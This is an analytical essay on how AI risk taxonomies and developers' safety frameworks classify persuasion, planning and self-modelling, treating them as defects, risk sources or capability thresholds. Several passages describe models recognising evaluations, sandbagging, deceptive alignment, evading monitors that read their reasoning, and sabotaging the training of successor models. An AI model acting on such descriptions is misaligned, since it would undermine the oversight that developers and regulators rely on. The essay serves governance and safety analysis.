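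The survey participants were worse at predicting what an ability would let people do. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. The question on persuasion had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

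This partly supports *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), which argues that even sophisticated risk taxonomies cannot reliably anticipate emergent harms that appear only in real use. But that argument is about harms, so it gives a developer a weaker excuse for failing to expect the capability itself.

People also misjudge what AI can already do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Such tasks depend heavily on planning. When the survey opened on April 20, the best published figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview,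 a model the AI company Anthropic had announced two weeks before the survey opened.

Signs inside a model may eventually give earlier warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes tests on five series of versions saved during the training of small public models. The researchers watched for an internal component that models need to copy a repeated sequence. In four of the five series, the component appeared earlier than the best warning they could get from the loss. It never appeared after the copying ability. The method requires knowing which component to look for, and nobody has a list of the components that persuasion needs.

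Language models do not yet help much with forecasting. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted how scores would change during a run, and overall their predictions were no better than repeating the latest score.

### Three ways to be surprised

People call an ability "unforeseen" when nobody aimed for it, when nobody expected it so soon, or when the developer expected it but left it out of the specification. These situations can overlap, but they have different implications for whether to call the ability a defect.

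Mythos Preview's hacking skills were unplanned, by its developer's account. Claw Times quotes Anthropic's statement that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If the specification neither asked for these skills nor limited them, the model did not depart from it by having them. Calling them a defect would then require another standard, such as a safer design the developer could have chosen.

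A developer can expect an ability it did not intend. Britain's AI Security Institute had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Anthropic's system card, the report it published on the model, includes tests of cybersecurity skills. A developer that runs such tests cannot plausibly say that cyber abilities in general were unforeseeable.

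A developer has a better excuse for not foreseeing an ability when testing fails to find it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even then, the developer knows its tests have this weakness and can record it as a residual risk.

Forecasters have misjudged when AI would help solve major problems in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician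 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters a week earlier still expected that proof in 2035.

When an ability arrives early, the mistake is in the company's plan, and the safeguard it had scheduled for later may be inadequate. Arriving early does not make the ability itself a defect. A company can allow for early arrivals because it knows roughly how far forecasts miss. If forecasts of Cybench scores have fallen 16 to 20 points short, a company that wants protection in place before a model scores 80% should have it ready by the time the forecast reaches 60%. Some developers' frameworks already tie safeguards to capability thresholds instead of dates.

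A developer has the weakest excuse when it expected an ability but left it out of the specification. The imaginary health-coach company is probably in this position. It chose to measure how persuasive its coach was, so it must have thought the coach might be persuasive. If only a breach of the company's own documents counted as a defect, the company could avoid defects by writing less down.

One response is to treat the gap in the specification as the fault, as the car standard ISO 21448 does. Another is to judge the product by a standard the company did not write, as product law often does. What a maker could have known matters to negligence and warning claims in the United States, and to the European defence for risks that science could not yet have discovered.

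A register could make it easier to check a company's claim that it did not foresee an ability. Before training, the company would record a dated forecast of which abilities it expects, at what level and with what margin of error. If the model later exceeded the forecast, outsiders could see whether the company had missed the ability, misjudged its timing, or expected it and done nothing. Companies may be reluctant to keep such a record, since a correct forecast of a harmful ability would be useful evidence for anyone who sued them.

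## Frameworks that list capabilities among failures and malfunctions

Several published taxonomies already cover persuasion, planning or self-modelling, so a company can start from one when recording which abilities it expects from a new model. Four frameworks come close to treating such abilities as flaws: a research database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an international scientific report, an academic review of large-scale risks, and a Chinese standards document. The suggestion that something is wrong with the model comes mostly from where the ability is listed, and the reasons for listing it there are often practical.

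### Having an ability and lacking one

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the database behind MIT's taxonomy of AI risks, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The seventh domain is titled "AI system safety, failures & limitations". One of its subdomains, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" (7.2), covers abilities that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, including persuasion, strategic planning and situational awareness. The next, "Lack of capability or robustness" (7.3), covers systems that do not fulfil their intended purpose, for example because they lack a skill. The domain therefore includes both dangerous skill at planning and a lack of that skill.

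Under the description of 7.2, a dangerous capability need not result from a mistake. Developers may design it on purpose, it may emerge unpredictably in training, the system may gain it through tools, or a user may supply it. System failure is also only one of three ways the capability can lead to harm, along with a malicious person and a system with bad goals. One passage mentions a scenario in which possessing dangerous capabilities is enough for people to lose control of a system. The capability would then be harmful by itself, but Slattery and colleagues take the scenario from earlier literature and do not argue for it.

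The odd pairing comes from how the team built the taxonomy. They collected 74 documents, copied out the risks as they were presented there, and looked for an existing taxonomy to sort them into. They chose one by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which divides the risks of language models into six areas, such as misinformation and malicious uses. The team sorted 100 risks into it, changed the categories to fit the ones that didn't belong in any, and repeated this with more risks.

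The most common leftover risks concerned the safety and security of AI systems and failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain for technical and performance problems and called it "AI system capability & safety". By the next version, they had renamed it "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The team split the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals only after sorting another 577 risks, because that subdomain mixed the behaviour of AI systems with their capabilities. The half about capabilities became subdomain 7.2, so dangerous capabilities got their own subdomain after the word "capability" had been dropped from the domain's title.

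The team had a good reason for the split, which follows the distinction between propensity and capability, but the parent heading looks more like an accident. The same domain includes AI welfare, the worry that people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer. The team put it there because "safety" could also mean the safety of AI systems from humans. Mistreatment by people is not a failure of the system, so an item's place in this domain is weak evidence that the item is a failure.

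### What the causal taxonomy adds

Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by its cause, in a separate scheme. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk ("entity"), whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal ("intent"), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment ("timing"). Each category has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. An early draft used "actor" instead of "entity", but an expert objected that a gun is not an actor even though people kill with guns.

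The team then counted how the source documents present the causes of each kind of risk. The remaining share in each pair of columns is "other".

| Subdomain | Caused by AI | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 87% | 4% | 9% | 58% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 6% | 81% | 82% | 1% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 74% | 8% | 52% | 14% |
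| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 90% | 7% | 70% | 14% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 66% | 18% | 5% | 72% |

Most risks in 7.3 are unintentional, as one would expect of failures, but most in 7.2 are intentional, and the typical one involves an AI system using an ability to pursue its goals. Dangerous capabilities therefore look more like fraud than malfunction in terms of intent, and the repository's own figures are evidence against reading the domain's title literally.

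Manipulation appears in both subdomains 4.3 and 7.2, but humans cause 81% of the risks in 4.3, while AI systems cause 90% of those in 7.2. Part of this gap probably comes from the sorting, since the team put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, and risks that emphasize a human culprit would tend to go to 4.3. The percentages for 7.2 are also based on fewer than 100 risks. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

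For a register, the causal scheme is probably more useful than the domains, because the writer has to name an event. In the health-coach example, a dishonest reseller caused 12 of the 60 expected illnesses. Those cases fit 4.3 because they have a human cause, are intentional and occur after deployment. The coach's own mistakes about medicines caused the other 48. These also occur after deployment, but they are unintentional and have an AI cause, so they fit 3.1, where one of the repository's examples is misleading information about medical drugs. An entry under 7.2 that said only "the coach is persuasive" would record no event or intent, and 60 illnesses a year may fall short of "mass harm" anyway.

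Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. On that advice, a developer would have to make its model meet a standard for persuasion listed under 7.2. For persuasion listed under 4.3, regulators would use measures aimed at people. But a register can't name "AI" as the owner of a risk, because an owner has to be accountable. Slattery and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they note that many supposed AI risks call for human intervention in design, development or governance. They also present the causal scheme as a record of how other authors attribute risks, and admit that many risks arise from people and AI systems together.

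### Manipulation and loss of control in the international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with eight topics in all. Manipulation is one of four topics under malicious use. The two topics under malfunctions are reliability and loss of control.

Planning is not one of the eight topics. The closest references are to agents, AI systems that act with limited supervision. Agents appear under reliability, because people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does harm, and under loss of control, because systems are getting better at operating autonomously. The loss of control topic also covers self-modelling, because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

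Putting manipulation under malicious use suggests that the abuser is responsible and that the remedy is to restrict access or monitor use. But Bengio and colleagues also describe harm without an abuser. Some companion apps that developers have optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence. The developer chose what to optimise, so the developer is the natural owner of that risk. Manipulative skill could also help a system evade oversight, which would place the same ability under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say that much of their evidence on misuse also applies to the other risks.

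Loss of control is an unusual malfunction because the risk grows as systems become more capable, whereas reliability problems usually become rarer as a product improves. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet capable enough to pose this risk. A system that kept evading its operators might be planning and persuading extremely well, and would be malfunctioning only in the sense that it was not doing what people wanted. Calling this a malfunction is still reasonable, because the word describes the system's conduct, as in the earlier example of a model that deceives its users, and not the abilities that make the conduct possible.

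The malfunction label suggests that the developer should test the system and correct it before release, not that planning or self-modelling is itself a fault. In fact, according to the introduction, the capabilities that make these systems useful also create new risks; for example, systems that can write working software can help create malware.

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so they probably did not mean the categories to assign blame. The division may partly reflect the concerns of the governments that commissioned the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Those governments had already named misuse and issues of control among the risks of the most advanced AI. Manipulation and loss of control fit easily under those two concerns, but an ability that contributes to both does not fit easily under either.

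### Abilities as sources of systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks posed by the most capable general-purpose models, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows the Act. For this rapid review, three researchers screened 1,452 academic documents and the team kept 86. From these it identified 13 kinds of systemic risk, such as loss of control and damage to democracy, and 50 sources of these risks.

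On this list, a source is a causal or contributing factor, so an ability can be included without being a fault. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach.) Nine of the list's 50 titles name an ability or capability, including trading, surveillance and "ability to persuade". Four others name something AI lacks or does poorly, such as moral reasoning. Like the MIT domain, the list includes both strengths and shortfalls, but its title does not call them failures.

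One entry, "Limitations in model generative accuracy", presents a strength as a shortfall. Its description concerns deepfakes that are convincingly realistic but entirely fabricated. A model that produces such a video has done what its user asked. If someone copied only the title into a register, the developer would try to improve the model's accuracy, which might make the fakes more convincing.

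"Model design enabling power-seeking" sounds more like a design flaw than any other entry. The title points to a choice by the developer, so the obvious control is a different design. But the entry describes a tendency to seek power or control that some models might develop. Such a propensity meets the three tests for a defect more easily than an ability does, because a perfect version of most products would lack it. The entry does not specify which design choices would produce the tendency, so a developer would not know what to change.

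The entry for "ability to persuade", by contrast, describes people who use AI to develop tools for manipulating others, so the toolmaker is responsible. A separate entry covers the widespread use of such tools, for which the natural control is to limit distribution. Neither entry implies that a developer should make its model less persuasive. Planning has no entry, and self-modelling appears at most indirectly, through "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share human goals during development and then behaves dangerously in use.

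Uuk and colleagues probably did not intend any of these placements as a judgement. They list the sources alphabetically, which is why persuasion comes between modifying pathogens and advertising. They call the taxonomy "purely descriptive" and take no position on whether any of the risks or sources is plausible. But they say that AI providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society, because systemic harms, like climate change, build up gradually and rarely have a single source. This argument does not depend on fault, so it would apply even to a provider whose model had no defect.

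The two academic taxonomies share authors. Uuk helped write the MIT paper, and Slattery helped write the review of systemic risks. The MIT paper lists persuasion as a dangerous capability, within a domain on failures, while the review lists it as a contributing factor. A simpler explanation than the authors changing their minds, though that is possible, is that the two projects needed different categories.

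### China's inherent and application risks

China's framework, published by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is the only one of the four that links its categories directly to safeguards. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), divides risks into inherent risks from the technology, application risks from its use and secondary risks from its wider effects. Each category has its own set of technical safeguards. Separate guidelines address model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who run them and those who use them.

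A company that treated persuasion as an inherent risk would therefore turn first to safeguards for the technology and guidelines for model developers. If it treated persuasion as an application risk, it would look at how people deploy and use the product, and more of the work would go to deployers and operators. For the health coach, the work would go to the company that trained the model in the first case, and mainly to the resellers and clinics in the second.

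The Chinese term translated as "inherent", 内生, means roughly "arising from within". It does not mean "defective", although an English reader might take "inherent" that way. Ziosi and colleagues use "inherent" in a similar way for hazards such as high voltage. An ability could be an inherent risk in this sense without anyone having made a mistake.

The framework's preface lists long-range task planning among recent technical breakthroughs and describes agents as getting better at planning tasks and using tools. It links higher productivity, but also new risks, to the shift from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 adds a separate risk-management framework for agents, about 14 pages long in the English version. This suggests that TC260 wants to manage what agents do, rather than remove their ability to plan.

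Earlier versions were closer to a plain list. The MIT team matched TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) to 15 of the 24 subdomains, including lack of capability and AI pursuing its own goals, but not dangerous capabilities. The team found the same pattern in the 2025 edition of the international report. Both documents evidently covered what AI might do and where it might fall short, but did not list a dangerous ability as a risk in its own right.

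Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the second version of the Chinese framework as a move from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI throughout its life cycle. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the third version keeps the core logic of combining risk classification with technical responses and broader governance. TC260 therefore intends its categories to guide what people do, but it can ask a developer to control an ability without implying that the model should never have had it.

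### Whether a catalogue is a verdict

Anyone who compiles a list of risks can reply that including an item does not mean judging it to be a defect. Hospitals record injuries under standard codes, including one for falls on stairs. That code helps researchers count such falls without implying that the stairs were badly built. A risk taxonomy likewise has to include things that might contribute to harm before anyone has settled who is at fault. If it included only proven defects, it would leave out most of the risks that people want to know about.

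This defence works well for the two academic taxonomies and the international report, all of which disclaim judgements that a verdict would need. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is, and without that information nobody can say whether an ability makes a product unreasonably dangerous. The defence is less relevant to the Chinese framework, which gives instructions as well as a list.

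The classification works less well once other people use the catalogue. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and suggest that auditors structure their work around the seven domains. They also say that an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it handles each relevant subdomain. These uses are sensible, but they give the headings some influence over decisions. A review team that finds persuasion under "failures & limitations" may start by asking what went wrong in training, when it would more likely have asked who might abuse the capability if the heading had been misuse.

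Summaries can also make a heading sound more definite. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes them as risks that arise from failures of AI systems, and includes loss of control among them. Both summaries are fair to the category, but someone who read only them could conclude that the abilities behind loss of control are failures too, which Bengio and colleagues do not say.

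A company can avoid most of this by copying the items from a taxonomy without the headings. It would use "persuasion" from the MIT list as a prompt to look for harmful events, record the cause, intent and timing of each one, and then decide whether any of them involved a defect. If it also copied the MIT heading, it would be relying on a title chosen before dangerous capabilities were listed under it.

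## Frameworks that treat capabilities as risk sources or thresholds

A company can safely copy the headings of some frameworks along with the items listed under them. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists persuasion, planning and self-modelling as possible sources of systemic risk, without implying that they are defects. The companies that build the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds. They decide in advance which levels of ability would be dangerous without extra safeguards, then test new models against those levels.

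### Three lists in the EU Code

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such risk "alone or in combination with other factors", which is very close to ISO's definition of a risk source. An appendix sorts examples into three lists. The first has 14 capabilities, including a model's ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive", to plan over long periods, and to reason about itself, which includes detecting whether it is being evaluated. The second has ten propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The third has 13 affordances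 and other factors, such as access to tools, the number of users and how easily an attacker can remove a model's safeguards.

Deception appears in two of the lists, so a register that copied them would distinguish the model that can deceive from the model that does in the earlier example. The Code splits autonomy in a similar way, listing the ability to operate without supervision as a capability and the amount of supervision people provide as an affordance.

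Many of the 14 capabilities are selling points, since customers want a model that learns new tasks, uses software and understands images. Several of the propensities look more like defects, because a perfect version of most products would not be biased or unreliable. The Code calls both capabilities and propensities sources of risk.

### Why the Code starts from capabilities

The Code starts from capabilities because the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through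 the businesses that build on the models.

This last definition compares a model with other models and does not mention harm or fault. A model falls under the chapter because it is unusually capable. If high-impact capabilities were defects, every model under the chapter would be defective, and it would be odd for the Code to set conditions for selling those models.

The definition also has two drawbacks. It leaves out harms that don't depend on advanced ability, such as those of the Starbucks scheduling software, and its standard of comparison rises as models improve. On a literal reading, a model's persuasive ability could stop counting as high-impact once newer models surpassed it, even though the people talking to the older model were no harder to persuade.

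### From source to decision

The Code's process starts with identifying risks and their sources and ends with deciding whether to sell the model. Suppose the health-coach company's model is advanced enough to come under the chapter, and the company signs.

The company lists the risks that its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and looks at the possible sources of each. The list must include four risks, whatever the product is for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Even a company that sells only health advice must therefore include manipulation.

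It then writes scenarios for each risk. For example, a political group might pose as a reseller and use long, personal conversations to turn several million patients against a vaccine. The coach's persuasiveness alone is not a scenario; this example adds a large number of users and someone who wants to do harm.

To analyse the scenario, the company gathers general evidence such as records of past incidents, tests the model, and traces the path from the source to the harm. The testing must include an open-ended part meant to reveal emergent properties and other unanticipated behaviour. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, as in an ordinary risk register.

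Whether the risk is acceptable depends on tiers, which the company defines by the model's capabilities and can supplement with propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. Suppose the company sets them at 20, 35 and 50 minds changed out of 100. The coach changes 30, which puts it in the first tier. But the Code also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements, weak tests and safeguards that people get around. With a margin of six points, the company treats the coach as if it changed 36 minds, so it must apply the safeguards it planned for the second tier.

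The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market, add safeguards, and repeat the whole sequence. The Code never requires the company to remove the ability. Its preamble favours methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities, for example by limiting biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's biomedical skills.

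The step from scenarios to tiers is the weakest part of this approach, because the scenario included users, resellers and motives, but a company can define its tiers without any of them. Two equally persuasive models could fall in the same tier even if one had a thousand users and the other a hundred million. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring each company to justify how its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, which is hard to do without considering the number of users.

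The Code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. This is close to the dated forecast that would let outsiders check whether a company had foreseen an ability. The EU's AI Office receives the estimate unredacted, so a signatory would find it hard to claim later that an ability covered by its tiers came as a surprise, though an ability for which it had no tier still could.

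### How companies choose their thresholds

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It calls that set a critical capability level and defines levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause severe harm that would not occur without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and lists it under misuse, which directs attention to the people who might abuse the ability.

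OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or irremediable. The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in this version.

An ability can fail these criteria without being safe. A harm that built up slowly over millions of conversations, and that people could correct along the way, would fail the last criterion however large it became. If an ability might be dangerous but does not yet meet the criteria, OpenAI can put it in a research category, where staff work on threat models and tests but no set safeguards apply. These categories include long-range autonomy, which depends heavily on planning, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately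 does badly in a test. To sandbag on its own initiative, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested.

OpenAI may soon replace this version. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said then that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer one covers the four risks that the EU Code specifies, including manipulation, which the older one no longer covers. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The health coach's 60 illnesses a year would not match that description, because they arise in 60 separate conversations.

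Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) tracks five "high-risk capabilities": CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, although the term usually describes an outcome. A risk register would list that ability under "source" and the loss of control under "event".

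Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, has four thresholds, none of which is about persuasion. They cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains.

### Planning as an early warning

None of these companies sets a threshold for planning alone. Microsoft uses planning as an indicator. It benchmarks models on six general abilities that it regards as precursors to the dangerous ones, including "Autonomy, planning, and tool use". A high score leads to a deeper assessment but does not count against the model. In that assessment, testers try to draw out each tracked capability and rate its risk as low, medium, high or critical.

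This suits planning, which contributes to many kinds of harm but causes few by itself. It also requires tests hard enough to tell strong models apart. Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. By the end of 2025, that rule would have excluded three of the four tests in the earlier comparison of forecasts with results. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing its early-warning tests, and a new test has no past scores to show whether a rise is unusual.

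Google examines planning indirectly, through broader abilities such as agency, reasoning and tool use. It also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, designed to warn the company if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. This is one way to allow for abilities that appear earlier than expected.

Singapore's GovTech gives planning more attention. Its framework for organisations that deploy AI agents maps each of an agent's capabilities to the risks that could follow. The row for planning therefore contains an event, such as the deleted backups in the earlier example, which is more useful to the people running an agent than a benchmark score.

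### Self-modelling, stealth and control

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for significant but not severe risks. A model reaches the level for "stealth and situational awareness" if it can discover and use facts about its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Self-modelling counts only when combined with the ability to evade oversight, so an AI health coach would not reach the level just by recognising the limits of its medical knowledge.

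When a model reaches the threshold, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have propensities that would lead to significant harm.

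OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, which combine planning with self-modelling:

- In tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert. It shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- In tier 2, it is roughly equal to a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, even when monitors read its reasoning.
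- In tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

These tiers mostly measure what a model can do. One tier 2 example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", so a model could reach that tier without ever having evaded anyone outside a test. Each tier also combines two abilities, so it is unclear where OpenAI would place a model that planned better than any expert but was bad at hiding what it did. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

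Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how a system is deployed as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors. The same model could meet the threshold there but not when deployed as a health coach. Because the threshold specifies the setting, a register could use it almost unchanged.

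Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about capability, propensity and safeguards. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that remain more likely. If one claim is wrong, the others may still hold, but self-modelling threatens several at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from its tests.

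### What happens at a threshold

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards rather than abandoning the product. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By September 1 it had decided that Astra did have them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them with little human direction, given suitable tools and access. OpenAI had never placed a model at the critical level before. It responded by strengthening the safeguards for the release, whereas the obvious response to a defect would have been to train the ability away.

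Google requires a safety case before externally releasing a model that reaches a critical level for misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Microsoft assesses the model again after adding safeguards and requires every rating to be low or medium. If it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently, it pauses development and deployment. Microsoft describes the second assessment as a rating of capabilities, but "residual risk" would be a more accurate term, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them.

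Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to the tools already available. This is the marginal reasoning that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. Anthropic allows it but promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

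The table shows how each framework classifies the three abilities and what follows from the classification.

| Framework | Persuasion | Planning | Self-modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Risk source, and part of a specified risk (harmful manipulation): the developer must always write scenarios, test and set tiers | Risk source: the developer considers it when identifying and analysing risks | Risk source, and a named contributor to a specified risk (loss of control): the developer must always assess that risk |
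| Google | Exploratory critical level, under misuse: safeguards and a safety case before external release | No level of its own: Google tests it as part of broader abilities | Tracked level, together with stealth: periodic assessment, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not a tracked category: no action | Research category, within long-range autonomy: work on threat models and tests | Research category, through sandbagging: work on threat models and tests |
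| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk with no published tiers: mainly monitoring after release | Part of the loss-of-control tiers: tests, and more safeguards if the risk is too high | Part of the loss-of-control tiers: tests, and more safeguards if the risk is too high |
| Microsoft | Tracked capability, if it can distort behaviour or beliefs at scale: a rating, and mitigation if high or critical | Precursor: strong results lead to a deeper assessment | No entry of its own; the closest is loss of control: a rating, and mitigation if high or critical |
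| Anthropic | No threshold: evidence that models lack a propensity to manipulate can support a safety argument | Part of the misalignment threshold: a safety argument and regular risk reports | No threshold of its own: Anthropic treats awareness of tests as a weakness in its evidence |

None of these entries classifies an ability as a fault, but the frameworks agree on little else. They differ most on persuasion, for which Google sets a critical level and Anthropic sets no threshold. The companies are assessing broadly similar models, so the differences probably come less from the models than from which harms each framework covers and what each company thinks it can measure. A company that based its register on one of these frameworks would inherit those choices. If it used Anthropic's, for example, it would need to add its own row for persuasion.

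### Who sets the thresholds

The main weakness of this approach is that developers largely set the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft's thresholds are qualitative. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

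These judgements become harder as a model approaches the threshold, which is when they matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers can also change their rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest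 protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

OpenAI's rewrite is awkwardly timed, since Constantin reported it 11 days after the company said it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Critics had already found the existing version too loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this version generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

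OpenAI presents its governance framework as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, but the published document has none for manipulation. The AI Office receives the full version, which may include them, but the public cannot check.

Developers can reply that the science is young and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. The rapid rise in scores on the hacking test Cybench in 2025 gives this argument some support, but it better justifies revising thresholds between models than revising them while a particular model's release depends on the result. Dated records of changes help outsiders tell which kind of revision a developer has made. Anthropic publishes such a record, and the Code requires signatories to include one whenever they update their frameworks.

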